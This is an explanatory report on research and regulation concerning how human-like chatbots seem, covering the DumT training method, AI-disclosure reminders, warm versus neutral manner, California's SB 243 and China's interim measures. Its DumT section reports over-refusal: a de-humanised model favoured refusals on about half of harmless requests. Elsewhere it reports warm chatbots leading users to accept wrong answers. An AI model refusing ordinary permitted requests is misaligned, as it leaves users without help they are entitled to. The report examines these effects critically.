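Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also used HumT in a training method they call DumT. They started with pairs of answers to the same question, where a person had preferred one of the two. They chose 500 pairs in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score, and trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to favour the preferred answers. For comparison, they trained a second copy on 500 preferred answers chosen without regard to tone.

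DumT produced a clearly less human tone than either the original model or the second copy. The researchers checked quality by testing whether a model favoured the better of two given answers, a test on which guessing would score about 0.5.

| Part of the test | Original | Trained without regard to tone | DumT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Easy chat questions | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
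| Mathematical reasoning | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Harmless requests to answer | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The DumT paper concludes that the method preserves performance, but the overall figure hides large losses. Performance on easy chat questions collapsed, though most of that drop also occurred in the copy trained without regard to tone. The drop is also partly an artefact, because the "better" answer in these pairs is often the friendlier one. The mathematics gain has a similar problem: 94% of the wrong answers contain "I" and almost none of the right ones do, so a model can do well just by avoiding the word.

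The loss on harmless requests is more worrying, because it appeared only with DumT. The model favoured a refusal in about half the cases where it should have favoured an answer. A railway that used DumT to make its chatbot less human-like might find that the chatbot refused ordinary questions.

People who compared answers from DumT and the original model preferred DumT's for 40% of the questions and the original's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who preferred DumT often found it more concise. The researchers didn't test whether people trusted DumT less when it was wrong or were less likely to become attached to it.

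A system prompt can also change the tone, but when the researchers used one to try to get the same result as training, the answers sounded "robotic" and people disliked them. Training can also make a model seem more human. In *HAL* (2026), people talked to two models side by side, and training one for human-likeness made them more likely to say that it felt human.

### Reminders that the agent is a machine

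Reminders that the partner is an AI are easy to add and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. The labelling experiments suggest that such reminders have a modest effect at best, because people who believed their partner was an AI felt somewhat less close to it but still grew closer as they talked.

In three experiments by Castiello and colleagues, with about 100 people each, participants felt closer to whichever version of a chatbot had a personality like their own. The experiments compared two personalities, but they did not compare a chatbot with and without a reminder that it is a machine. Such a reminder could still weaken the bond with both versions, so the results don't establish UX Magazine's conclusion that transparency is no safeguard.

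The wording of a reminder can also defeat its purpose. One of the people who rewrote replies for Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI". The new reply disclosed that the speaker was an AI but still implied that it had grown up.

A reminder may do little for someone like the widower, who already knows that his companion is a program, but it would be more useful to someone who has started to doubt this. The labelling experiments can't show how such a person would react, because their participants learned at the start what they were talking to, and most of the exchanges lasted minutes.

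### Adapting the manner to the task

A developer could also make a chatbot neutral only where a friendly manner is likely to do harm. The best evidence for this comes from *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information in which participants could check the chatbot's answers elsewhere. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral.

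This is closer to a direct measure of over-trust than the ratings in most earlier experiments. It is especially worrying because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that warmth training makes models less accurate, so a warm chatbot could both give more wrong answers and persuade people to accept more of them. A chatbot that answers questions about medication should probably be plainer than one that helps plan a birthday party.

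Teaching users about chatbots may help too. In the same experiment, participants with better chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. People who know more about chatbots may differ in other ways, though, so teaching wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Some participants also trusted the chatbot too little and checked every answer, and making the chatbot colder could make this worse.

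### Why not make every chatbot less human?

Users disagree about how human a chatbot should seem. Most people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey wanted a more human-like AI. But when Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky analysed hundreds of thousands of choices between two answers, the preferred answers had a slightly less human tone. The largest gap, in a dataset called PRISM, was only about 4%. For greetings, people tended to prefer the more human version, but the difference was not significant.

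Both results can be right. People comparing two answers to a question may dislike pleasantries that delay the information, while people who ask for a more human-like AI may want one that understands them better. HumT measures only tone, so a chatbot could become better at understanding people without scoring higher.

Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports a similar distinction in a survey of 140 adults aged 60 to 89 in Singapore who talked to Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with a cartoon avatar. Those who found it more human-like were less inclined to use it, but those who found it authentic and felt socially close to it were more inclined to. The researchers didn't vary the design, so the survey can't show that a less human-like Ami would attract more users.

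Some people also benefit from a warm companion. Singh and colleagues cite two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, although the trial with first-semester students found no such benefit. A developer who makes every chatbot colder would take comfort away from users in no danger of dependence. The effects may also differ between countries, as the trust ratings from Brazil and Japan suggest. HumT relies on English text and American habits of speech, so a company that used it worldwide could remove politeness that users elsewhere expect.

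### California's law on companion chatbots

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The governor approved the law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to tell all users.

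When a company knows that a user is a minor, California law also requires it to disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the company must remind the user that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

For users of any age, companies need a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer people at risk to crisis services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, they must publish this procedure and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The duty to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention does not start until 1 July 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims.

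An earlier draft went further, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would have required the three-hour reminder for all users and made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules cover a chatbot's emotional role more directly. On 10 April 2026, five government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, which took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the official text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 applies the measures to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

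Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists companies' main duties as following content rules, carrying out safety assessments, taking measures against addiction, and giving extra protection to minors and elderly users. The rules don't cover customer service chatbots that offer no continuing emotional interaction, so a Chinese railway's chatbot, for example, could still apologise for a late train. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence as one of the growing risks that form the background to the rules.

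### How the rules compare with the experiments

Of these requirements, California's disclosure rule is the closest to what researchers have tested. The labelling experiments suggest it will correct users' false beliefs about who is talking but only slightly reduce how close they feel to it.

The three-hour reminder has much weaker support. None of the experiments covered here tested one, and few participants talked long enough at a time to have seen it. A teenager who talked to a companion for an hour every evening could become deeply attached without ever triggering the reminder, because the law counts time within a continuing conversation, not total use.

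China's requirement to prevent addiction addresses attachment itself, but it is hard to turn into a measurable limit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer is a fairly clear sign of relying too much on a chatbot for information, but that there is no equivalent threshold for emotional support. A safety assessment could include long conversations like those in CoMPASS and check whether the chatbot encourages users to replace other people with it. Regulators would first need human raters to agree on which replies encourage this, since CoMPASS's two AI judges often disagreed about whether the simulated user's behaviour had changed a model's replies at all.
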